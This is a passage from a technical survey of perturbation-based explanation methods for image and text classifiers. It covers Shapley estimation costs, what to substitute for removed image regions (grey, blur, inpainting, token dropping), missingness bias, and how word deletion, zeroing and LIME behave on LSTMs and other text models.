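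Segmentation mattered more than the choice between these formulas. Replacing a regular 7-by-7 grid with SLIC, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position, raised the average for the linear fit from 15.0 to 17.4 and for the RISE formula from 15.8 to 18.0. Spreading the scores over pixels through soft-edged masks, as RISE does, improved every combination tested. Much of the advantage that papers attribute to one named method over another may therefore come from its masks and segments. Pihlgren and Främling add that an explanation with a higher score on this kind of test is not necessarily more useful to people.

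### The price of a better estimate

Computing time still limits the Shapley-based methods most. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) divided a photograph of a brown bear into 247 regions and drew 50,000 samples to estimate a matrix from which Shapley values can be calculated. Collecting 1,000 samples took roughly an hour, so this photograph would have needed about 50 hours at that rate. The matrix holds more information than a set of attributions, so it takes longer to estimate than attributions alone.

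*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) and *ShapleyOG* (2026) each propose an estimator aimed at getting more accuracy from the same number of runs. The image tests in *ShapleyOG* use 14 superpixels for a ResNet18 classifier and 16 patches for vision transformers. At that size, researchers can run every mask (16,384 or 65,536 of them) and compare an estimate with the exact answer. For 60 or 247 regions, no exact answer is available, so researchers have to infer accuracy from smaller cases.

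Some methods train a second network to produce the attributions directly. FastSHAP does this for Shapley values, and *FW-Shapley* (2025) extends the approach to a weighted version, with tests on three collections of small images. Once trained, the second network explains an image in one pass, whereas KernelSHAP needs a new set of masked copies for each image. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) compared five attribution methods on six image datasets by the size of the region each needed to reach a chosen level of confidence. FastSHAP generally needed smaller regions than the others, while KernelSHAP needed much larger ones and its results were more uncertain. But the second network has to be retrained for every new classifier, and because its attributions are predictions, they may be wrong for an unusual photograph.

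## What should replace the part of an image that is removed?

All the methods described so far calculate their scores from images whose hidden regions have been filled with something else. A good replacement has to remove the region's information and leave an image that resembles the network's training data. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured both properties for eleven common replacements on ResNet50, a convolutional network. They measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell as the replacement covered more of the image. They measured resemblance by the distance between the network's internal activations for the altered image and those for its nearest match among ordinary images. None of the eleven did well on both, and those that removed more information generally moved the image further from the training data.

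### What simple replacements leave behind

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, took 1,000 photographs of birds, traced each bird with a segmentation program and filled its outline in four ways. One was inpainting, in which a separate network, the inpainter, generates content to fit the surroundings. They then ran Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier that had correctly labelled 92.3% of the original photographs, on the altered photographs. The last column of this table shows its accuracy after each replacement.

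| Replacement | Removes | Leaves | False evidence it can add | Accuracy without the bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Fine detail | Rough shape and colours | Smooth, out-of-focus areas | 26.4% |
| Grey | Colour and texture | Outline | Flat patches with sharp edges | 13.3% |
| Region's own mean colour | Texture | Outline and average colour | Flat patches with sharp edges | Not tested |
| Noise | Colour and texture | Outline | A strong, fine-grained texture | 4.4% |
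| Generated content | Whatever the surroundings don't predict | Whatever they do predict | Invented objects and textures | 8.9% |

Blur removes the least information. Fong and Vedaldi use it for their learned masks, but a blurred bird keeps its posture and broad colours, which are often enough to identify the species. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire ImageNet photographs, the class probability still averaged 0.32. A search for the smallest blurred area that removes the class can therefore blur the whole of some photographs without succeeding.

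The accuracies are only a rough measure of removal. A bird's surroundings contain information about its species, so accuracy could stay above the chance level of 0.1% even if the bird were completely removed. The low accuracy with noise also doesn't show that noise removes more than inpainting does, because the noise may push the network towards some other class.

Flat colours have a different weakness, which Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) demonstrated in *Inpainting Insights* with a photograph that InceptionV3 labelled "band-aid". They ran LIME with eight fixed colours: black, the mean colour of the superpixel, of the whole image and of the neighbouring superpixels, and four kinds of median colour. None of them led LIME to rank the band-aid as the most important superpixel. According to Lindl and colleagues, LIME struggles when the replacement is close to the original colour or when the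 shape of the superpixel reveals its content. Both problems probably apply to a band-aid, since filling it with its own mean colour changes little and any other colour leaves a band-aid-shaped patch. Their evidence that the network used the band-aid is that the gradient pointed to that superpixel, which is persuasive but doesn't establish the correct answer.

### When the network responds to the mask

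ResNet-50 correctly labelled one of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs as a freight car, with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered this to 0.391, and greying out pieces of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. The grey pieces themselves probably caused much of the second drop, because the drop was smaller when an inpainter filled the same pieces of background with plausible scenery. Comparing the two grey-patch results could therefore overstate how much the background matters relative to the car.

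To find out how common this is, Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs, with 500 masked copies of each, and recorded the network's most probable label for every copy. About 20.5% of the 100,000 labels belonged to just three of the 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). If the labels were spread evenly, those classes would get 0.3%. When an inpainter filled the masked regions instead of grey, the spread was almost even. The exact percentage may not hold for ImageNet as a whole because the photographs weren't chosen at random. The researchers picked 100 for which inpainting made LIME much steadier and 100 for which it made LIME much less steady.

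If the classifier labels most masked copies of an image "jigsaw puzzle", the probability it assigns to the original class is near zero whichever superpixels are hidden. LIME's regression then has almost no variation to fit, and its heat map changes with the random seed.

Occlusion has a milder form of the problem. A grey square of 53 by 53 pixels placed outside the object's bounding box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted square. Occlusion with a grey square therefore attributes importance to the area around the object. Some of that attribution may be genuine, because the network may use the background, and an inpainter that restores the background would hide that use.

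Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this kind of distortion missingness bias. After they removed random regions from a photograph of a flatworm, a convolutional network labelled it "crossword puzzle", which the masking pattern resembled. A vision transformer given the same photograph either kept its original label or gave one that fit the remaining regions.

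A convolutional network needs a replacement because every pixel must have a value, but a vision transformer can do without one. It cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. It processes the tokens as a set, so one can remove a region by leaving out its tokens. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that transformers suffer much less from missingness bias. It adds that removing pixels at random can change a classification more than removing them in an orderly way, because the scattered pattern adds information.

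Leaving out tokens is the cleanest available way to remove part of an image, but it doesn't work on convolutional classifiers, and switching to a transformer would mean explaining a different model. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, which in principle reveal the outline of the gap. In addition, a transformer trained only on complete images has never processed an incomplete set of tokens.

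### Filling the gap with generated content

For convolutional networks, the main alternative to a fixed replacement is an inpainter. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) combined an inpainter with a learned mask. Their method, FIDO-CA, searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the classification when the inpainter fills in the rest. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, its map highlighted part of the net around the fish. An earlier method's map had missed the net. Chang and colleagues suggest that FIDO-CA can isolate compact areas of relevant context.

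Agarwal and Nguyen object that this asks the inpainter to invent a whole background from an object, when its training had taught it to fill holes in a scene. When they tried this on 50 bird photographs, the invented backgrounds contained stray feathers and beaks. They therefore used the same inpainter, DeepFill, only to fill in what a mask deletes. They added it to occlusion, to LIME (the result is LIME-G) and to a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks, and tested all three on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Lower is better in both parts of this table:

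| Method | Localisation error, usual replacement | Localisation error, inpainting | Deletion score, usual replacement | Deletion score, inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 41.9% | 39.0% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.1% | 26.6% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Learned mask | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The localisation error is the share of photographs in which a box around the strongest part of the map overlaps too little with a box that a person drew around the object. The deletion score is the average class probability in the pixel-deletion test from the previous section. Inpainting improved every entry, but some gains were tiny. With learned masks, it reduced the localisation error by about seven photographs out of 2,000. Occlusion with inpainting located objects barely better than a box around the entire image, which has an error of just under 40%.

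Inpainting brought no gain in several respects. LIME-G did no better than LIME on the saliency metric, which measures whether the network still recognises the object in a crop of the highlighted area. Adding the inpainter to the original learned-mask method didn't improve its maps, so Agarwal and Nguyen simplified the method before adding the inpainter. Inpainting made the maps steadier in most comparisons. With 150 superpixels, the rank correlation between LIME maps from different random batches rose from 0.16 to 0.38. But the correlation between occlusion maps made with different patch sizes fell from 0.40 to 0.32, although it varied a lot between images. Plain LIME was also steadier than LIME-G on a group of images that mostly showed birds and medium-sized objects. Agarwal and Nguyen suggest that DeepFill works better on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects.

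Lindl and colleagues replaced DeepFill, now an old inpainter, with LaMa, a network of 27 million parameters that uses Fourier transforms to use information from the whole image when it fills a hole. Diffusion models produce more realistic content, but LaMa is much faster, and LIME needs about 1,000 filled copies per explanation. Their method, LILI, makes only one other change to ordinary LIME.

LIME's superpixels often miss a thin rim of the object, and a good inpainter can rebuild the object from that rim. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips almost completely, but LaMa drew them back in. Lindl and colleagues therefore widened each superpixel by a few pixels on every side before inpainting, and LaMa then drew background instead. In their examples, the class probability fell sharply with an expansion of 8 pixels, but stayed high with no expansion and with LIME's mean-colour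 fill.

To check realism, they compared 10,000 real photographs with 50,000 masked copies of them. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which describes each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its activations in a late layer of InceptionV3 and then computes

$$d^2 = \|\mu-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where the subscript $g$ marks the altered images. The distance was 6.7 for LILI, 30.5 for plain LIME and 56.5 for LIME-G. On this measure, then, the older inpainter's images were less realistic than those with flat colours. However, the measure can't detect a failure to remove anything. An inpainter that redrew every hidden region exactly as it was would get a perfect distance of 0, because the copies come from the same photographs as the reference set.

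A separate test therefore has to show whether the explanations improved. Lindl and colleagues used the saliency metric on 100 images. It crops the image to the smallest rectangle that contains the highlighted superpixels, enlarges the crop and computes

$$s = \log\big(\max(a, 0.05)\big) - \log p$$

where $a$ is the crop's share of the image area and $p$ is the class probability for the crop. A small crop that the network still classifies with confidence has a low score, which is good. The mean was −1.625 for LIME, −1.744 for LIME-G at its best setting, and −1.816 for LILI with masks widened by 3 pixels. The gap between LILI and LIME corresponds to a crop about 17% smaller at the same class probability. That is a modest gain, and it compares LIME with the best of four LILI settings on the same 100 images. Widening the masks by 8 pixels made LILI's mean worse (−1.692) than not widening them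 at all (−1.766), perhaps because a wide mask also covers parts of neighbouring superpixels.

LILI was slightly less stable than LIME. Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 images ten times with different random masks and measured how well the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME-G 0.723. One likely reason is that LIME always fills a given superpixel with the same colour, while an inpainter's content depends on which other superpixels are hidden. The result for LIME-G contradicts Agarwal and Nguyen, who found it steadier than LIME. The two experiments used different classifiers, fill colours for LIME and measures of agreement, and Lindl and colleagues also widened LIME-G's masks, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LILI and 4.4 seconds with LIME.

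### Replacing snow with snow

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Picard and colleagues use this case to argue against inpainting. An inpainter fills a masked patch of snow with more snow, so the evidence remains in the image. It also replaces a masked animal with snow, which adds evidence for "wolf".

The consequences are easy to calculate for a simple classifier. Suppose its score for "wolf" is the share of the image covered by snow. The animal occupies 40% of the photograph, and the snow to its left and right occupies 30% each, so the score is 0.6. This table shows the attribution of each region when it alone is hidden:

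| Region | Grey replacement | Inpainted snow |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0 | −0.4 |
| Snow on the left | 0.3 | 0 |
| Snow on the right | 0.3 | 0 |

Grey replacement gives the right answer here. With inpainting, the snow appears irrelevant and the animal appears to be evidence against "wolf", though the classifier doesn't respond to the animal. Hiding several regions at once, as LIME does, hardly helps. If 30 of an image's superpixels contain snow, only about one random mask in a billion hides them all, so masking almost always leaves some snow for the inpainter to copy.

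Picard and colleagues also show that two very different masks, one of them made of random pixels, can lead a diffusion model to reconstruct much the same picture. The classifier's output is then about the same for both masks, so it doesn't show which pixels mattered more.

One reply to the objection is to use wider masks. This works for rose hips, where the clue is a thin rim, but not for snow, because widening the mask by a few pixels still leaves plenty of snow visible. A mask wide enough to hide all the snow would cover the entire background, and the inpainter would again have to generate a scene from the animal alone.

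Another reply is to choose a replacement that doesn't depend on the image. Grey meets this condition, as does the unrelated picture that the anchors method can superimpose on hidden regions, but neither is necessarily neutral. When Picard and colleagues gave ResNet50 images consisting entirely of a common replacement, it assigned many of them to some class with confidence. They therefore searched for an image that is empty from the network's point of view. If $g(x)$ stands for the values that enter the network's last layer, the replacement is

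$$x^* = \arg\min_x \|g(x)\|^2$$

The search keeps each spatial frequency at its average strength over the dataset, so the result shares some statistics with natural photographs. If $g(x^*)$ reaches zero, the class scores consist only of the last layer's constant terms. This replacement offered a better compromise between removal and familiarity than the standard ones, but it looks very different from one network to the next, and computing it requires access to the network's internals. It is also neutral only as a complete image, because a piece of it placed next to part of the original image creates a visible edge, and the network's response to that piece may no longer be zero. Picard and colleagues designed it to score explanations, but they note that perturbation methods could also use it.

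*POMELO*, by Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, extends LIME in a different direction. It uses a generative model to produce complete new images instead of filling holes, so the rest of the image doesn't have to fit a remaining patch of snow. According to *POMELO*, the generated images should match the data distribution, differ enough from one another and stay close to the image being explained. The last two requirements conflict. If wolves and snow nearly always occur together in the generator's training data, they will inevitably appear and disappear together in realistic samples too, which makes it hard to tell which of them the network responds to.

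One can also keep the unrealistic images but count them for less. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, give each masked copy an "inlier score" $s$ between 0 and 1. With $c(\cdot)$ for the highest similarity between an image's features and those of any class, the score of a masked copy $P$ of image $x$ is

$$s = \frac{c(P) - c(\text{grey})}{c(x) - c(\text{grey})}$$

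cut off at 0 and 1. An intact image therefore has a score of 1 and a fully grey one has 0. They then multiply the class probability of each copy by its inlier score before RISE, occlusion or LIME uses it.

For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the correction improved RISE's deletion score slightly, from 0.116 to 0.113, but on the smaller PASCAL VOC collection the score got worse, from 0.187 to 0.212. Qiu and colleagues report an improvement on PASCAL VOC using a modified deletion score, but that version multiplies by the inlier score that the correction itself uses, so it favours the correction. The correction helped most clearly in the roughly 7% of cases where RISE produced almost the same map whatever the image. On ImageNet, the share of these maps with their highest point on the object rose from 79% to 95%. For LIME, Qiu and colleagues offer only example images and the preferences of 39 raters, who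 judged ten images selected from those on which the two maps visibly differed.

Multiplying the probability by the inlier score can also make irrelevant regions seem important. Suppose the intact image has a probability of 0.9, and covering some irrelevant grass with a grey square doesn't change it. If the altered image has an inlier score of 0.7, its corrected probability is 0.63, so occlusion gives the grass an attribution of 0.27 instead of 0. An unfamiliar image then counts as evidence against the class, when it should count as weak evidence either way. Reducing the altered image's weight in LIME's regression would avoid this.

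Changing the background is a more direct way to test for reliance on snow. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, did this for a network that detects harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay in Alaska. They cut the seals out of 44 photographs and pasted them into 15 generated environments each. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of the 660 composites, most often on beaches, rocks and snow. When they replaced the seals with plausible ice or water, detections disappeared in 36 of the 44 photographs. Together, these results are good evidence that the detector depends more on the animals than on their surroundings. The researchers conclude that it relies specifically on the seals' body shape, but the experiment can't separate shape from colour and texture, because removing a whole seal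 removes all three.

They also tried to turn the seals into boats. The image generator produced a convincing boat in only 20 of the 44 photographs, and the detector labelled 10 of those 20 boats as seals. A grey patch could not have revealed this confusion. However, a person must decide what to test with such edits, and the generator, Stable Diffusion, is slow. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite five days on one graphics processor for 50,000 images. At that rate, the 1,000 image copies used for a single LIME explanation would take about 2.4 hours.

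### Odd inputs or realistic ones

People disagree about what should replace the removed part partly because they want different things from an explanation. Some want to know how the network's output depends on certain pixels, whatever the other pixels are. They have to accept odd inputs, because only an odd input breaks the usual link between, for example, an animal and its habitat. Others want to know which parts of a photograph matter among images that could really occur, so the network's response to a grey square is irrelevant to them.

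An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A network's score for "duck" is 1 if a duck's head is visible and 0 otherwise, so the tail has no effect on it. In real photographs, ducks with tails also have heads, so an inpainter always fills in a head when the tail is visible. If both regions are hidden, it fills in a duck one time in ten.

| Region | Grey, one region hidden | Grey, Shapley value | Inpainting, one region hidden | Inpainting, Shapley value |
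|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Tail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

When grey replaces the hidden region, the head gets all the credit under both methods. With inpainting, hiding only the head does not change the score, because the inpainter restores the head from the tail. The Shapley value also includes the order in which the tail is uncovered first, which raises the average score from 0.1 to 1 because the inpainter can then add a head. Each region comes first in half the orders, so each gets half of the 0.9 increase, or 0.45.

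The tail's value of 0.45 correctly reflects that a photograph containing a duck's tail will almost certainly be labelled "duck", but it doesn't show that the network examines tails. Grey replacement is better for finding out what the network uses, but only if the network responds neutrally to grey, and the jigsaw puzzles and crosswords show that it often doesn't.

Averaging over many plausible replacements, instead of drawing just one, doesn't remove the difference. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) describes a generator that samples possible contents for a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the surrounding 24 by 24. The score without patch $i$ is then an average over these samples:

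$$f(x_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}_i \sim p(\cdot\,|\,x_{-i})}\big[f(x_{-i}, \tilde{x}_i)\big]$$

Under this definition, a patch receives a high attribution only if it is relevant to the class and can't be predicted from its surroundings. A patch from the middle of a zebra's flank would score low even if the network relied heavily on stripes, because the neighbouring stripes predict it. A patch with an unusual marking would score higher.

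In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) favor realistic inputs. Their definition of feature attribution requires the data distribution to support an explanation, and they find that many existing model-agnostic methods don't satisfy this. The requirement rules out conclusions drawn from jigsaw-like images, but it also limits what an explanation can establish. If every wolf in the data stands in snow, only an image from outside that distribution can separate the effect of the wolf from that of the snow. The seal study faced the same choice, since some of its generated backgrounds were offices and city streets.

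## What goes wrong when words are removed from a text?

Researchers remove words from a text in four different ways, and a recurrent network processes a different input each time:

- Deletion shortens the sentence by one word.
- Zeroing keeps the word's position but sets its embedding to zero.
- An unknown-word token also keeps the position. It is the vocabulary entry that stands for any word the vocabulary lacks.
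- Substitution puts another real word in the position, usually one that a language model rates as likely there.

### What an LSTM does with the gap

The LSTM equations show why these inputs have different effects. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, write the forget gate as

$$f_t = \sigma(W_{fx}x_t + W_{fh}h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

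where $x_t$ is again the current word's embedding, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous output state, the $W$s are weight matrices, $b_f$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps each value to between 0 and 1. The input gate and the candidate values have the same structure. Zeroing the embedding removes only the term with $x_t$. The network still takes a step, and the earlier words and the constants determine how much of its memory it overwrites.

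In an earlier example, a word changed one entry of the memory from 0.6 to −0.6. This table continues the example with invented gate values for each kind of removal.

| Treatment of the word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Deleted | No step | No step | No step | 0.6 |
| Zeroed | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.32 |
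| Substitute word | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.74 |

The word's effect on this entry is 1.2 when measured by deleting the word and 0.92 when measured by replacing it with the unknown-word token. The difference also carries over to later words. If every later forget gate were 0.9, 35% of the difference would remain after ten more words. But the later gates depend on the output state, which has also changed, so the difference may fade faster or grow. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second network that reads the sentence backwards, so removing a word disturbs the states on both sides of the gap.

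Zeroing can make even punctuation look important. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) show a classifier that gave the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Zeroing the second comma lowered the probability to 0.890. They argue that networks tend to give lower probabilities to unfamiliar inputs, which makes unimportant words seem to contribute.

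Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, call deletion "omission" and zeroing "occlusion". One formula covers both, for runs of $N$ neighbouring words (N-grams). The score of word $t$ for class $k$ in text $X$ is

$$\phi_N(t,k,X)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[s(k,[e_1\ldots e_{|X|}])-s(k,[e_1\ldots e_{t-N-1+j}]\,\|\,\bar{E}\,\|\,[e_{t+j}\ldots e_{|X|}])\Big]$$

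Here $s$ is the raw class score before the softmax, $e_1$ to $e_{|X|}$ are the embeddings, and $\|$ joins sequences together. For omission, $\bar{E}$ is empty, and for occlusion it consists of $N$ all-zero embeddings. The formula removes each run of $N$ words that contains word $t$, one run at a time, and averages the resulting drops in the score. If $t$ is the fourth word and $N = 3$, the runs are words 2 to 4, 3 to 5, and 4 to 6.

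Poerner and colleagues trained LSTMs and similar networks to predict whether an upcoming verb is singular or plural. Zeroing single words identified the verb's subject more often than deleting them did. Poerner and colleagues suspect that deletion disrupts the syntax too much.

### "This movie is not bad"

Suppose a classifier's raw score is positive for praise and negative for criticism. The scores in this table are invented.

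| Text | Meaning | Grammar | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| This movie is not bad | Mild praise | Complete | 1.0 |
| This movie is bad | Criticism | Complete | −2.0 |
| This movie is not | Unclear | Incomplete | −0.5 |
| This movie is | None | Incomplete | 0 |

Deleting "not" reverses the meaning but leaves an ordinary sentence, so the classifier's response to it is probably reliable. Deleting "bad" leaves a fragment that few reviews contain, and the fragment's score of −0.5 may mostly reflect how often "not" appears in negative reviews.

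Omission with $N = 1$ gives "not" a score of 1.0 − (−2.0) = 3.0 and "bad" a score of 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5. These add up to 4.5, but deleting both words lowers the classifier's score by only 1.0. Adding "bad" to "This movie is" lowers the classifier's score by 2.0, so the positive omission score for "bad" is easy to misread as a sign that the word is positive by itself.

Shapley values, which average over both orders of adding the words, are 1.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad", and these do add up to 1.0. But "not" lowers the score by 0.5 when "bad" is absent and raises it by 3.0 when "bad" is present, so 1.25 describes neither case.

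No other set of single-word scores can solve this. A constant plus one number per word gives three adjustable values to reproduce four scores, and the best fit misses each of the four by 0.875. What it leaves out is the interaction, the part of the score that appears only when both words are present:

$$1.0-(-2.0)-(-0.5)+0=3.5$$

Du and colleagues give a similar example, "I do not dislike cabin cruisers". A method that scores single words may correctly mark "dislike" as negative but miss that "not dislike" counts in the other direction. A method can score phrases too, but their number grows quickly with the length of the text. A five-word sentence has 15 runs of one or more neighbouring words, and a 160-word review has 12,880.

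The problem isn't limited to recurrent networks. Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), who studied a convolutional text classifier in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, point out that deleting a word can also change what the words around it contribute.

### Erasing words from three recurrent networks

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used word removal to compare a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM. All three rated sentences from film reviews on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. If $p$ is the probability of the correct label, the network's loss is $L = -\log p$. The importance of a word $w$ is the relative increase in the loss when one erases the word, averaged over the test sentences that contain it:

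$$I(w) = \text{average of } \frac{L_{\text{without } w} - L}{L}$$

The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the scores it reports fit this version. These are some of them:

| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 9.5 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| worst | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| love | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |

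Li and colleagues think the gates probably make LSTMs better at focusing on words that express sentiment. The higher scores could also come from higher confidence, because dividing by $L$ inflates a word's importance when the network was already almost certain. The bidirectional LSTM's highest score was 104, for "masterpiece". In a single sentence, a fall in $p$ from 0.99 to 0.35 would give that score, but so would a much smaller fall from 0.999 to 0.90.

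Negative scores, which mean that the network did better without the word, are more useful because they reveal errors. In the sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", erasing "skip" cut the bidirectional LSTM's loss by 83%. Other examples include "bonehead" in the compliment "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The network had trouble with sentiment words whose context cancels or reverses their usual meaning.

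Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label, much like Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game for images. There are too many sets to try them all, so they trained a second network to choose the words. Its reward was $1/|D|$ if removing $|D|$ words changed the label and zero otherwise, minus a penalty for choosing scattered words.

Li and colleagues tested this on hotel reviews averaging 120 words, with separate ratings for rooms, service, location and value. In the published examples, the second network mostly chose phrases about the rating in question. To change a bidirectional LSTM's predictions, it removed more words than it did for a memory network, which uses attention, and it sometimes removed passages about other aspects of the hotel. Li and colleagues conclude that the memory network is the better model. The LSTM's low accuracy on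 room ratings, 29.8%, supports this, but the search could also have missed a smaller set of words that would have changed the LSTM's prediction.

### Predictions that survive on two words

Papers don't always distinguish between the kinds of removal. Kim and colleagues describe Li and colleagues' method as zeroing, while Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, describe it as removing the word from the sentence. Feng and colleagues studied the words that such methods rate as unimportant, using a procedure they call input reduction. They deleted the least important word, recalculated the importance of the rest, and repeated this as long as the prediction stayed the same. To find the shortest result, they kept several partly reduced versions at each step and didn't always delete the lowest-scoring word.

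Feng and colleagues shortened inputs for three tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers questions about a paragraph, and in VQA, it answers questions about a picture. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They shortened only the question or the hypothesis. They also asked people to do each task on 200 examples that the models had answered correctly.

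| Task | Average words left | People's accuracy, full text | People's accuracy, reduced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neutral | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The SQuAD accuracies measure overlap with the correct answer. The models made the same predictions on the full and reduced texts because the procedure stops before a prediction changes. For instance, when the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people compared the reduced texts with texts cut to the same length by random deletion, they preferred each kind about equally often.

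Feng and colleagues mostly blame the models rather than the importance scores. In one example, a model was given a paragraph about where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the word with the lowest score was "Broncos". Without that word the question has no single answer, but the model still gave the correct answer to the original question with high confidence. The low score was therefore accurate, since the model didn't need the team's name. The model had never been trained to be less confident when a question lacks essential information.

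However, the importance scores themselves are unstable. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, deleting one other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A heat map for the full sentence doesn't show that the scores can change this way.

Feng and colleagues then trained the models further, rewarding them for spreading their probability evenly over the possible answers on reduced texts. Accuracy on normal examples barely changed. The average length after reduction rose from 2.27 words to 4.97 for SQuAD, but only from 1.50 to 2.20 for SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 for VQA. All three models date from 2017, so the results may not apply to later transformers.

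### LIME for text

LIME removes many words at once. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default procedure for a document with $d$ distinct words:

1. The program draws a number $s$ from 1 to $d$, each equally likely.
2. It picks $s$ distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them.
3. It makes 5,000 copies this way and runs the model on each.
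4. It weights each copy with the same kernel as for images, applied to the fraction of distinct words deleted.
5. It fits a linear model with one coefficient per distinct word.

A copy of "This movie is not bad" with words removed might read "movie bad", and one copy in five is empty. In "The food was not bad but the service was bad", the two occurrences of "bad" always disappear together and share one coefficient, although only the second is a complaint.

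The linear model also ignores word order, because it records only which words are present. Poerner and colleagues therefore reject this sampling for recurrent and convolutional networks. Their variant, LIMSSE, runs the network on 3,000 extracts of one to six neighbouring words. The extracts keep the local word order but can't show links between words further apart.

Mardaoui and Garreau's main result is an exact formula for the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows. With a wide kernel and a long document, a word's coefficient is roughly proportional to the difference between the model's average score over copies that contain the word and its typical average over copies that contain some other word. The formula also implies that the explanation for the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations.

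For a model that returns 1 if $p$ particular words are all present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives these words equal coefficients and all others nearly 0. Mardaoui and Garreau's approximations imply that each of the $p$ words gets about

$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

which is 1 for one word, 0.5 for two and 0.3 for three. These coefficients shrink more slowly than those for images, where a shape spread over $p$ superpixels gives each about $1/2^{p-1}$. LIME hides about half the superpixels in nearly every image copy, but a text copy can lack any number of words, so more copies contain the whole set.

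LIME finds the words a simple model uses, but it doesn't show how the model combines them. If a model returns 1 only when "not" and "bad" are both present, LIME gives each word a coefficient of about 0.5. It gives the same coefficients for a model that adds 0.5 for each word separately.

The results for specific models cover simple decision trees and linear models based on word frequencies, not neural networks. As with images, the guarantee that LIME's coefficients are close to the formula requires an impractically large number of copies, which grows with $d^9e^{10/\nu^2}$. In practice, coefficients from 5,000 copies agreed well with the formula for a Yelp review with 35 distinct words. The kernel width can still change a coefficient's sign. In one example, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

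### Substituting likely words

To avoid unfamiliar sentences, Kim and colleagues replace a word with many plausible alternatives and average the results. They call this input marginalisation. BERT, a transformer trained to predict hidden words, supplies the probability of each alternative:

$$p(y\mid x_{-i})=\sum_{\tilde{x}_i\in V}p(y\mid\tilde{x}_i,x_{-i})\;p(\tilde{x}_i\mid x_{-i})$$

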